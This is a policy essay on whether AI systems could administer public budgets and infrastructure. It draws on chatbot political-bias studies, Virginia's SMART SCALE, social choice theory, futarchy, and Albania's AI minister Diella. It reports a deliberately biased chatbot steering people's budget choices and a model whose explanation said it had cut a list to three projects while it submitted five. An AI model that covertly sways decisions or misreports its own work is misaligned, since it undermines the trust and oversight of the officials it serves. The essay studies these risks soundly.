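*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a politically biased chatbot can sway people who make the final spending decision themselves. The study had 299 American participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each played a city mayor and divided leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed their division to a chatbot, discussed it for at least three messages and then submitted a final version. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, and hidden instructions made it liberal, conservative or neutral.

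The largest shifts came when people talked to a model with the opposite politics. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget.

| | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

With $10 million to divide, Democrats in this group cut education by an average of $570,000 after a short conversation, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of $240,000 to $900,000. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, the Democrats' shifts in education and veterans' services were statistically significant, as were the Republicans' in education and public safety. The other changes in the table could be due to chance.

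The chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques whatever their politics, but the conservative one emphasised citizens' safety and the liberal one a more equitable society. Just over half the people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias. Those who did were not significantly less influenced by it, though the groups were too small to rule out some protection.

Fisher and colleagues built the bias in deliberately, so their result does not show that ordinary models lean this way. A slight, accidental bias would probably influence people less. They also measured opinions only immediately after participants used the chatbot. Real mayors, moreover, have staff, lobbyists and knowledge of last year's budget. But the participants had written their own budgets before the chatbot replied, and a council that starts from a model's draft, with no figures of its own, may be easier to steer.

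### Newer models and clearer instructions

GPT-3.5 is very old, and the Chicago study used 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By October 2026, testers were using GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their makers may have changed the tendencies described above, so a city should not assume that a current Claude model would favour pensions or low sales taxes.

Research on newer models has tested decisions close to budgeting. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had twenty models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, assign tasks to twelve smaller AI models of unequal ability. Giving more tasks to the most capable recipients was more efficient, while spreading them out was more equal. The researchers measured efficiency as correct answers per unit of cost and scored equality from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every recipient gets the same number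 of tasks.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty language models, range | 0.42–0.64 | 35–69 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 34 |
| Recipient with the fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 39 |
| Recipients with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122 |

Shi and colleagues describe most of the models as strongly utilitarian, but their figures suggest something less principled. The models' allocations were much more unequal than random choice would have produced, yet even the most efficient model achieved little more than half the efficiency of a simple rule. Grok 4 scored 0.62 on equality and 35 on efficiency, and the rule of helping whoever had received least did better on both. Threats and temptations in the prompt made the allocations more equal, while limits on answer length made them less equal. The recipients were programs, and nobody's welfare depended on the outcome, but a city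 would not want its repair list to vary with the length of the report it requested.

"Fair" is just as open to interpretation as "well". *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgements of fair shares with those of several models, including GPT-5.6-Terra. Each person or model received some of ten items, and three others received the rest. Under proportionality, a share is fair if its owner values it at a quarter of the whole or more. Under envy-freeness, which is stricter, nobody may prefer another person's share. Suppose four districts divide a set of projects that each district values at $100 million in total. A district with projects it values at $30 million has more than its quarter, but it would still envy a neighbour whose projects it valued at $40 million.

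The models favoured the stricter standard more than people did. The researchers examined the reasoning of three models and found that the standard they applied depended largely on the question. When the models saw only their own share and had to say whether it was acceptable, they tended to check whether it came to a quarter. When they saw every share and could swap, they thought more about their own gain. The models were judging their own shares as imaginary claimants, and a planner dividing projects among districts might reason differently. Still, a council that asks whether every district has an acceptable share could get a different answer from one that asks whether any district would prefer another's share.

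Stating the goal exactly should remove much of this latitude. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) has models devise ways of choosing public projects from residents' votes, and its prompts specify what to maximise. One version maximises the average cost of the chosen projects that each voter approved, and another maximises the average number of them. Suppose a town with $1 million can build either a $1 million library, which half its voters approve, or ten $100,000 crossings, each approved by 30 per cent of voters. The library scores higher on cost, with an average of $500,000 per voter against $300,000 for the crossings. The crossings score higher on number, with an average of three approved projects per voter against half a project for the library. A model told only to follow the residents' wishes would have to choose between these measures itself.

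A direct test would ask one current model to plan the same city twice, first with a vague mandate and then with stated goals and weights, and compare how much the plans varied under each. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán leave explicit budgetary constraints to future work, and such comparisons for infrastructure seem to be rare. If the variation disappeared under explicit goals, a council could address the model's leanings by writing clearer instructions. If some variation remained, the council would also need to check the plans.

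### Balanced answers and balanced budgets

Developers have mostly measured political neutrality in what their models write. Anthropic wants Claude to treat opposing viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). Its test sends a model paired requests from opposite sides, such as requests for essays for and against a policy, and an AI grader judges whether the model helped both sides equally. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, the company used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics.

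Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Graders did not always agree. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes GPT-5 rating some pairs as even-handed even though one answer did not engage with the request.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a 99 per cent even-handedness score for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run site, found no information on how many prompt pairs were used, what graded them or the margin of error. The site's own test rated two of the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. That fits the announcement, but the test is too small to confirm it.

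In its study of GPT-5, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses showed political bias. That figure covers all responses, including those to requests for recipes or computer code, most of which give a model little chance to be partisan. According to The Decoder, OpenAI built the test mainly for English and American contexts, using its own definitions.

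Independent researchers found a similar balance in Sweden before the 2026 election. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues. Most models stayed near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no single party, but Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender.

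Models can behave very differently when they have to choose. In a study of nearly 500 races in the American midterm elections, researchers asked models which candidate to vote for and told them not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, states that GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97 per cent of its answers and Grok 4.7 the Republican in 92 per cent. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface and that ChatGPT users would get different answers. The objection is fair for ChatGPT, but a city building an AI administrator would probably use the developer interface too.

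A budget also forces a choice, because a city can spend each dollar only once. Suppose a council asks a model for the best case for renewing the hill district's mains first, then for the best case for the river district. If the two essays were equally good, the model would get a perfect score for even-handedness. But it might still put the river district first every time the council asked it to schedule the work. The test would miss this because it compares answers to paired requests for opposing sides, and a request for a schedule has no opposing version.

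Most spending choices also don't divide clearly between parties. A model could favour housing over pensions, or new tramlines over old pipes, without helping either side in an election, and a test of partisan essays would miss that preference. A model that always chooses the Democratic candidate might still rank leaking pipes by household-days, exactly as a Republican council had instructed. The city could check by giving the model each party's spending goals in turn and having engineers assess whether it planned equally well for both.

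## Can elected bodies set the goals and leave the AI the means?

Engineers can check whether a model plans equally well for each party only if the parties have said exactly what they want. The best reply to critics of neutral administration also depends on this. Simon argued that every decision combines value premises with factual ones. If so, elected officials could supply the values and an AI administrator could work out what follows from them. They could arrange this in at least four ways.

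| Arrangement | What people supply | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in advance | The objective, weights and limits | The AI finds the best plan |
| A menu | The final choice | The AI first finds the undominated plans, those that no other plan dominates |
| Residents' preferences | Votes or comments | The AI picks projects to match them |
| Futarchy | A measure of welfare | Betting markets pick the policies and the AI carries them out |

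### Weights in advance

Virginia has chosen many of its transport projects in roughly the first way since 2016, with human staff doing the calculations. *SMART SCALE* (Schewel, 2026), a presentation by the state's deputy transportation secretary, says the earlier process was opaque and seemed driven by politics. In 2014 both houses unanimously passed a law that requires "an objective and quantifiable analysis" of each project's benefits relative to its cost.

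By law, the factors are congestion, safety, accessibility, economic development, environmental quality and, in larger urban areas, land use. A board appointed by the governor sets the weights, which vary by type of area in the Commonwealth Transportation Board's *Adoption of Policy and Approval of Guides for Implementation* (2023). Staff divide each project's weighted benefits by the state money requested for it, and the board votes on the final list.

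| | Safety | Congestion | Accessibility | Economic development | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest urban areas | 15% | 45% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Rural areas | 40% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |

Suppose a roundabout scores 60 for safety and 10 for congestion, while a new traffic lane scores 10 for safety and 50 for congestion. They cost the same and score nothing on the other factors. In a large city the lane wins by 24 points to 13.5, and in a rural area the roundabout wins by 25 to 9. The staff who calculate the scores don't have to decide whether safety matters more than congestion.

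Interest groups argued about the weights in Virginia's project scoring process. Sundquist (2015) reports in *Virginia adopts multimodal, competitive project scoring process* that an early proposal gave congestion a weight of 35 per cent in the most populated areas. A group with close ties to the construction industry wanted more, and a blog that favours denser development wanted less. The board settled on 45 per cent.

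Publishing the formula also improved some applications. One applicant proposed a $25 million widening of John Marshall Highway, which had no congestion, and the project ranked 369th out of 404. After a study with the state, the applicant instead requested $1.6 million for rumble strips, signs and lighting, and that project ranked 13th out of 433. In the 2025 round, the board awarded $983.6 million to 53 of 270 applications (Cline, 2025, *Va. transportation board approves nearly $1 billion in funding for SMART SCALE projects*).

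Some important choices were outside the weights, including the order in which staff allocate two funds. They start with the fund divided among the state's districts, then turn to the one for projects of statewide or regional importance. At the board's request, they recalculated the latest round with the order reversed and every score unchanged. Twelve projects gained funding and five lost it. The Richmond district's total fell from $338.5 million to $230.3 million, while Fredericksburg's rose from $90.3 million to $146.9 million. Schewel cautions that local governments might have submitted different projects under different rules.

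She also says that staff "do not influence outcomes or determine results". This is a fair description of the scoring, but staff proposed many of the current rules after a review in 2023. An AI administrator that scored the projects could also propose rules, and could work out in advance which districts would gain from each one.

### Can people know their values beforehand?

Charles Lindblom doubted that officials could set goals first and choose the means afterward. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he contrasted two ways of making policy, which the University of Utah's *Muddling Through* sets side by side. In the first, officials clarify their values, then look for the best means to achieve them. In the second, which Lindblom thought closer to real practice, they compare a few concrete policies and work out their values as they go. According to Social Science Works' *Charles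 Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, he also thought people should not try to define their values in the abstract.

Lindblom also noticed that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. One councillor may want a pedestrian crossing to protect children and another to bring customers to the shops, and both will vote for it. If the council first has to decide how to weigh safety against trade, the two may argue for months.

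Virginia's experience partly supports him. The *SMART SCALE Process Review Summary* (2023), from the state's transport planning office (OIPI), found that land use had come to supply more than 40 per cent of all benefit points. Staff tested several rule changes on the previous round, in which they had recommended 152 projects.

| Rule change | Projects added | Projects dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition of statewide projects | 1 | 25 |
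| Statewide ranking for all statewide money | 20 | 6 |
| Congestion forecast ten years ahead | 5 | 5 |
| Land use as a multiplier, with other weights raised | 27 | 48 |
| New measures of economic development | 12 | 9 |
| All five | 30 | 69 |

The board accepted some of these changes and altered others. It set the congestion forecast at seven years ahead instead of ten, and it dropped land use as a scoring factor altogether. DCist's *Virginia transportation board approves project funding changes* describes this as a blow to Northern Virginia, whose dense neighbourhoods had scored well. A month later the board reversed itself and adopted the staff's milder version of the land-use factor. Virginia Mercury (2024) reports that board members had come to believe state law required the factor.

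Board members may have discovered what they valued by looking at the results, as Lindblom would expect. Some may also have changed the weights to get more money for their own regions. The votes alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. The Boston case supports Lindblom more clearly, since the district had consulted the public on its aims and many families objected only when they saw the new school hours.

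A council can answer much of this objection by first choosing between real plans and letting the AI administrator infer the weights from those choices. In the city with the old water mains, renewing the river district first means paying $350 for each extra household-day of running water. If the council chooses the river district, it values a household-day at more than $350. If it then rejects a scheme that would cost $600 per household-day, it values one at less than $600. The AI administrator can make any decision that would be the same at every value between $350 and $600, and refer the others to the council. If the council later refuses to pay $300, it has either changed its mind or never had a settled view, and the AI should ask the council before it plans anything else.

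The political scientists Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger object more broadly that optimization needs an objective before it starts, whereas democratic politics is partly a way of finding out what the objectives should be. People reinterpret their values over time, as they have with gender roles, and procedures such as elections let them revise earlier decisions. König and Wenzelburger would therefore keep algorithms out of setting society's goals, but they accept that algorithms can help choose the means where the objective is clear and stable and similar decisions come up often.

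Replacing worn pipes meets both conditions better than deciding whether a city should expand into farmland. But even a settled issue can become political again. Delegation need not stop this kind of learning if the council can change the objective whenever it likes, but it can deprive the council of evidence. If a bus planner never records how far people walk, councillors won't have figures that might persuade them to care about walking distance. The city should therefore keep measuring some things that the objective leaves out.

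### A menu of plans

The second arrangement doesn't require anyone to state weights. The AI discards the dominated plans and the council chooses from the rest, though a great many may remain.

Suppose a city wants a faster bus route and could close any of ten stops. Each closure saves time for passengers who ride straight through but gives the people who use that stop a longer walk. There are therefore 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible plans, and switching from any one to another makes some passengers worse off.

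No council will compare 1,024 plans, so the AI has to choose a few to show. If it shows five plans and all of them close the stop outside the dialysis clinic, it has decided that patients will lose their stop before the council begins its debate. The range of plans shown can also influence the council's choice. Itamar Simonson's 1989 experiments on consumer choice found that people were more likely to pick an option when it was a compromise between two others. The council may therefore lean towards closing four stops when the options are two, four and six, but towards closing six when they are four, six and eight.

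The council can limit this influence by setting rules for what goes on the menu. It might require the present service, the best plan for each affected group, and a few plans spaced evenly between them. Any councillor should also be able to ask for another plan. Members of Virginia's board used this power in 2023, when they proposed an alternative to the staff's proposals and OIPI calculated its effects as well. An AI could answer such requests in minutes, which would make them practical for opposition councillors and residents' groups, though they would still have to work out which plans to ask for.

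### Arrow's theorem

A council may not have a consistent preference for the AI to follow. Suppose nine councillors, in three groups of three, rank three ways to spend the same money.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Pipes | Buses | Crossings |
| Group 2 | Buses | Crossings | Pipes |
| Group 3 | Crossings | Pipes | Buses |

The council prefers pipes to buses, buses to crossings, and crossings to pipes, each by six votes to three. If it votes on pipes against buses first and then puts the winner against crossings, crossings win. If it starts with buses against crossings, pipes win. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome, which is a good reason not to let the AI set it.

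The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is a general problem. He considered rules that turn the rankings of two or more voters into one group ranking of at least three options. The group ranking has to be consistent, so that if pipes rank above buses and buses above crossings, pipes also rank above crossings. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings the voters have.
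- If every voter prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how voters rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- No one voter's preferences always prevail.

Scoring systems can have a problem similar to the one Arrow's third condition rules out. SMART SCALE's *How to Read a Scorecard* explains that Virginia expresses each measure as a percentage of the best result among that year's applications. Suppose safety and congestion count equally, and projects A and B cost the same.

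| | Crashes prevented | Hours saved | Benefit score | Benefit score after C applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 40 | 83.3 | 45.8 |
| Project B | 6 | 60 | 80.0 | 57.5 |
| Project C | 40 | 0 | – | 50.0 |

Project A ranks above project B until an application for project C moves B ahead. This happens even if C costs ten times as much as the others and so will not be funded. A city can avoid this reversal by giving a fixed number of points for each crash prevented, but it would then have to decide how many.

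A council can still make collective choices despite Arrow's theorem. The theorem applies to rankings, and a council could also ask how strongly people feel, though it would need some way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. Majority voting is also consistent when councillors are choosing a single number, such as the annual budget for mains, and each prefers amounts closer to her own ideal. In that case, the middle councillor's ideal wins. For harder questions, the council has to choose a voting rule, and it should do so before anyone knows which plan the rule will favour.

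### Asking residents directly

Participatory budgeting already lets residents vote on projects. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (Damle and Faltings, 2025) draws on a library of about 1,200 votes, many of them on community projects in cities such as Amsterdam, Kraków and Warsaw.

Officials have to choose a rule for counting the votes. Suppose a town can afford five of ten proposed crossings, which all cost the same. Sixty voters in the east approve the five eastern crossings, and forty in the west approve the five western ones. A common rule funds the projects with the most votes per dollar, so the east gets all five. A proportional rule would give the east three and the west two. Both rules follow the residents' votes, but the officials who choose between them decide whether the west gets any crossings.

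Language models could let residents explain what they want in their own words, or could even guess what they want. Damle and Faltings tested this with three open models on 24 votes from the library that researchers had run with online workers. Each vote had 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. Damle and Faltings gave the models the ballots, GPT-4o's plain-language descriptions of the ballots, or only the voters' age, sex and education.

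| What the models saw | Answers in the right format and within budget | Voter approval, as a share of what the votes-per-dollar rule achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 80% | 67% |
| Descriptions of votes | 75% | 70% |
| Age, sex and education only | 72% | 68% |

Damle and Faltings find it promising that the models did about as well without the votes as with them. But the models also made poor use of the votes when they had them, since a short program that ranked projects by votes per dollar would have scored 100 per cent by definition. One model picked five projects that cost $815,825, although the budget was $500,000. Its written explanation described cutting the list to three, but it submitted all five. Given a different vote with the same budget, it stopped after spending $137,000 and wrote that the next project would exceed the budget.

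Current models are well ahead of these and would probably make fewer such errors. A city does not need a language model to add up votes. The models would be more useful for sorting thousands of written comments, but GPT-4o's tidy descriptions are a weak test of that task because real residents contradict themselves and leave things out.

Guessing preferences from age or education is harder to justify, even if the guesses are accurate. A model might predict that older residents want benches, and a pensioner who wants a cycle lane could not vote against that prediction. The city would also have no record that anyone had asked for the benches. A prediction could help officials notice whose views were missing from a consultation, but they should then ask those people.

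### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson would let betting markets choose the means. In *Futarchy*, he describes a system of that name in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and a policy becomes law when a betting market "clearly estimates" that it would raise that measure. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy gathers information badly, and that he wants to replace that part of it and "leave the value part alone".

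A city could try a smaller version. Suppose a council defines an index from 0 to 100 that combines water cuts, travel times and household bills, and is considering a ten-year programme to renew the mains. Traders buy and sell two contracts. The first pays $1 for each point on the index in ten years if the city adopts the programme, and the second pays the same if it does not. Once the city decides, it cancels all trades in the contract for the option it rejected and refunds the traders. If the first contract trades at $62 and the second at $60, traders expect the programme to raise the index by two points, and the city adopts it.

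Hanson argues that such markets gather information well because people who know more can profit by correcting the price. For example, betting markets beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. This is evidence that markets can forecast, but it doesn't show that governing by those forecasts would work. Hanson calls futarchy "as yet untried". The World Bank's *Vote on values but bet on policies* points out that it is hard to judge the idea without a trial and hard to imagine an existing government agreeing to one. Some blockchain organisations have since used similar markets to make decisions, but they manage their members' money rather than public infrastructure.

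Local projects would also be hard to price. Renewing one street's pipes might raise the index by a hundredth of a point, while a recession could lower it by five points, so few traders would bother to study the project.

Officials who used these markets only for advice could misread them badly. Suppose a city will build a flood barrier only if a survey shows that a river is dangerous.

| | Expected damage without barrier | Expected damage with barrier |
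|---|---|---|
| River is dangerous | $100 million | $60 million |
| River is safe | $10 million | $8 million |

The barrier reduces damage in both cases. But before the survey, traders will expect $60 million of damage if the city builds it and $10 million if it does not, because building it would be a sign that the river was dangerous, so the barrier would look harmful. Hanson's rule should reduce this problem, since the city would follow the market price instead of the judgment of officials who had seen the survey.

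Discretion would remain with the people who define the index, measure it and propose the policies. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson wants independent agencies to do the measuring and courts to strike down some improper changes to the definition. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that people can separate values from beliefs so easily. An AI administrator that carried out the winning policy would have to not bet on it, or its owner could profit from making the policy fail.

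### Which tasks could a council delegate?

Democracies already give important decisions to bodies that voters can't remove, such as central banks. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out when this is legitimate. His first three conditions are that the public broadly agrees on the purpose, that politicians have trouble keeping a promise (as when they are tempted to cut interest rates before an election), and that the body does not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018) lists two more: a clear goal that people can monitor, and tools that experts confidently expect to work.

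Tucker does not think expertise is enough to justify putting decisions beyond politicians' reach, because experts can advise in public while politicians decide. This seriously weakens the case for putting an AI administrator beyond a council's reach because it plans better than people do, since the council could get the same plans from an AI adviser. Even the need to make a promise credible is not enough by itself, as Baltensperger (2019) explains in a review of Tucker's book.

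Tucker's first three conditions sort infrastructure tasks roughly as follows.

| Task | Agreed purpose? | Are politicians tempted to break a promise? | Big choices about who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and treating drinking water | Yes | Yes, to save money | Few |
| Routine renewal of mains to a set standard | Mostly | Yes, because neglect shows only later | Few, if the standard is the same everywhere |
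| Timing traffic lights | Mostly | Rarely | Few, within set limits |
| Setting water charges | Partly | Yes, before elections | Many |
| Closing fire stations | No | Sometimes | Many |
| Choosing a new tram route | No | Sometimes | Many |

Water treatment and routine renewal come closest to meeting all three conditions. A council might bind itself to a minimum rate of renewal so that it couldn't quietly divert the money each year. Traffic lights don't need that protection, because an AI can time them every day while the council keeps the power to overrule it. Tucker's strict conditions are for bodies that politicians can't easily overrule.

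Water charges are a harder case. Tucker counts Britain's utility regulators as independent agencies, so some democracies do delegate such decisions. A council could follow them by deciding how to split the cost between rich and poor households and letting an independent body work out how much money the system needs.

Tucker's design also relies on features of human institutions that an AI would lack. He expects officials to keep to their mandate partly because they care about their professional reputation. He also wants committees that deliberate and vote, so that disagreement becomes public and members stop each other from substituting their own goals. Nine copies of one model would probably agree far more often than nine engineers, so their agreement would be a weaker check.

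No list of suitable tasks will stay right forever. Tucker writes in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that "what counts as politics can be determined only through politics itself", much as Weber thought. Treating drinking water is usually uncontroversial, but it would become controversial if residents began to object to fluoride.

### Safeguards and how well they work

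Virginia's law requires the state to publish the weights, the results and a recommended list at least 150 days before the board votes. This gives losing applicants time to check the arithmetic and lobby the board. The process seems to have earned some trust, since most respondents to OIPI's survey from outside the state's transport department viewed it positively. But Schewel acknowledges that it can take a while to master and feels opaque. An AI administrator could answer a resident's questions about a single score, which would help more than a longer manual.

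Publishing the reasons for a decision helps only if they are the real ones. A scorecard shows the calculation that produced the ranking, but a language model's explanation may not, as when the model described three projects but submitted five. An AI administrator should therefore take its reasons from the optimizer's actual inputs and report which figure would have to change to reverse the decision.

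Appeals can correct a rule for everyone, as when a Dutch court rejected the designers' reading of the rules on students' travel expenses. They can also leave a faulty rule in use, as with Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income. In 2017 a tribunal ruled against the method in individual cases. The government did not contest those rulings, but it kept using the method until 2019. A city that loses an appeal should have to recheck every similar decision and publish the result, so that other residents don't each have to appeal on the same grounds.

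Regular reviews can catch problems that no single applicant would notice. Virginia's review showed how much land use had come to dominate the scores. It also found no consistent bias towards cities over rural areas when it tested that common complaint. But the transportation secretary ordered that review, and a politician who likes the results may never order one. A fixed review date would avoid this. Reviews also give every interest group a new chance to change the weights, so holding them too often would bring back the instability that the law was meant to end.

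The last safeguard is to send contested trade-offs back to elected officials. Virginia's method does this in a small way. Staff stop when the next project on the list costs more than the money left, and the board decides how to spend the remainder, which was $95.7 million in the latest round. A more useful trigger for an AI administrator could be political disagreement among councillors. If their own values for a household-day range from $200 to $500, any decision that changes within that range should go to the council. That would include the order of the hill and river districts, which changes at $350, but not a choice that changes only at $5,000.

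Too many referrals would overwhelm the council, which might then start approving the AI's suggestions unread. One remedy is to group similar cases so that a single vote settles fifty streets. Another is to refer only cases above a certain cost, though a cheap decision can still matter a great deal to the people on one street.

The council can set a range only for the values it has thought of, so no trigger will catch everything. Suppose the renewal crews uncover an old burial ground. The objective has no term for graves, so an optimizer would keep the crews digging, while a language model might make up its own rule. Tucker says independent agencies should consult elected politicians before using their powers in ways nobody had foreseen. An AI administrator could follow the same principle by pausing the work and asking the council. If waiting is dangerous, as with a burst main at night, it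 should take the step that is easiest to undo, such as closing a valve and sending water tankers, and leave the permanent decision until morning.

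## Who controls an administrator that is called neutral?

An AI administrator that stops work at a burial ground and waits for the council answers to the right people only because of its settings: its objective, weights, written instructions and permissions. Suppose the council in the city with the old mains has voted to value a household-day of running water at $300, which sends the crews to the hill district first. A week before the election, an aide to the mayor logs in and raises the figure to $400, which sends the crews to the river district, where the mayor needs votes. The system applies the new figure as accurately as the old one, and would do the same for an aide from any party.

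A non-partisan official, in Heclo's sense, serves any lawful government and knows the difference between a council vote and a request from the mayor's office. Anyone who can reach a system's poorly protected settings can control it, so the system is not non-partisan in this sense, even if it serves every party's aides equally well.

### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI avatar, as State Minister for Artificial Intelligence, in charge of overseeing public procurement (EUISS, 2025). Rama said the system would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). Earlier political avatars had proposed policies or tracked what voters wanted. According to AlgorithmWatch's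 *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Diella is different because it would probably help to pick winning bids, although the government had not published how.

There is still no public evidence that Diella has decided a tender. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal, and in practice it still helps people apply for services, according to Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a summary of a New York Times report. An IT expert told Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, that nothing public showed it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In September 2026 the economy minister hoped to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. In November Rama said the government was ready to start building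 its new purchasing system. He wants Diella to oversee technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids, but people will still make the decisions, according to the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

Koha also mentions an analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations that credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial. That claim is hard to reconcile with the government's own timetable. Rama's November speech included encouraging figures, such as a fall in procedures without open competition from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. If the figures are right, other reforms deserve the credit, because Diella did not exist for most of that period.

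Diella's legal status is also weak. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, observers treat the appointment as symbolic because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. This gives voters someone to hold accountable, but it also gives a party leader control of a supposedly neutral system. Opposition members protested in parliament and boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. They suspected that the government would use Diella to hide corruption, though Fortune (2025) reported that they did not explain how.

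They could have explained it with a scoring formula. Suppose two firms bid to build a pumping station. Firm A scores 100 for price and 50 for experience, and firm B scores 80 and 90. If price has a weight *w* and experience has the rest, the totals are

firm A: 100*w* + 50(1 − *w*) = 50 + 50*w*

firm B: 80*w* + 90(1 − *w*) = 90 − 10*w*.

Firm A wins if *w*, the weight on price, is above two thirds. At 70 per cent it wins by 85 points to 83, and at 60 per cent it loses by 80 to 84. An official who knows roughly what each firm will offer can therefore choose the winner by choosing the weight, and even an evaluator that nobody can bribe will confirm the result. The official could also require every bidder to have built three such stations in the past five years, which might exclude firm A before the scoring starts.

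Albanian law does little to prevent this. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) examines 2024 amendments that allow AI to help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions, freeze and unfreeze tenders when someone complains, and monitor contracts. The amendments do not settle how to monitor the AI or which institution is liable when it goes wrong. Brojka concludes that the government has not substantiated its claim that AI will reduce corruption. Her paper dates from May, and the cabinet has since approved further changes to the procurement law.

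### Two corruption cases

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and runs the government's digital systems. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which relays an investigation by the reporters' network OCCRP. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

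No trial has tested the allegations, and by mid-August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused. Later that month police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors call a central figure in the alleged scheme, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026). The High Court replaced the house arrest of the agency's former director with a duty to report twice a month and a ban on leaving the country. She was still under investigation in October, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK*.

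In a separate case about infrastructure, Belinda Balluku, a former deputy prime minister who ran the infrastructure and energy ministry, is a main defendant in an investigation of 12 tenders for projects that include the Llogara Tunnel. The allegations include corruption, unequal treatment of bidders, money laundering and abuse of office. Albanian Daily News' *Businessmen Among 32 Defendants in Major Public Tender Investigation* (2026) reports 32 defendants, but the file prosecutors sent to court on 16 November covered Balluku and 27 others, according to Kosova.Today's *SPAK dërgon në gjykatë dosjen ndaj ish-zv kryeministres Balluku* (2026). Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026) reports that the allegations involve €400 million in public contracts. The court has set a preliminary hearing for 11 December 2026, according to Miha (2026),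 in *Gjykata e Posaçme cakton seancën paraprake për Belinda Ballukun*. Balluku has denied wrongdoing, and no court has yet ruled on the charges.

Neither case is evidence that Diella did anything wrong. But if the prosecutors are right, some of the people who rigged tenders ran the state's computer systems and others had power over its largest contracts. Both groups could have kept that power after a machine took over the scoring. Albania had already moved procurement online in the 2000s, and that system won praise for spreading contracts more widely and making them more transparent (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Software can close off some routes to corruption, such as bribing a clerk to lose a rival bidder's paperwork. It could do more if it recorded every change to a tender's criteria and sent the record to prosecutors or auditors outside the agency's control.

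### Washington's definition of neutrality

Rama promised protection from bribes, while the US government has been more concerned about political slant in the models themselves. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truth-seeking, which includes answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

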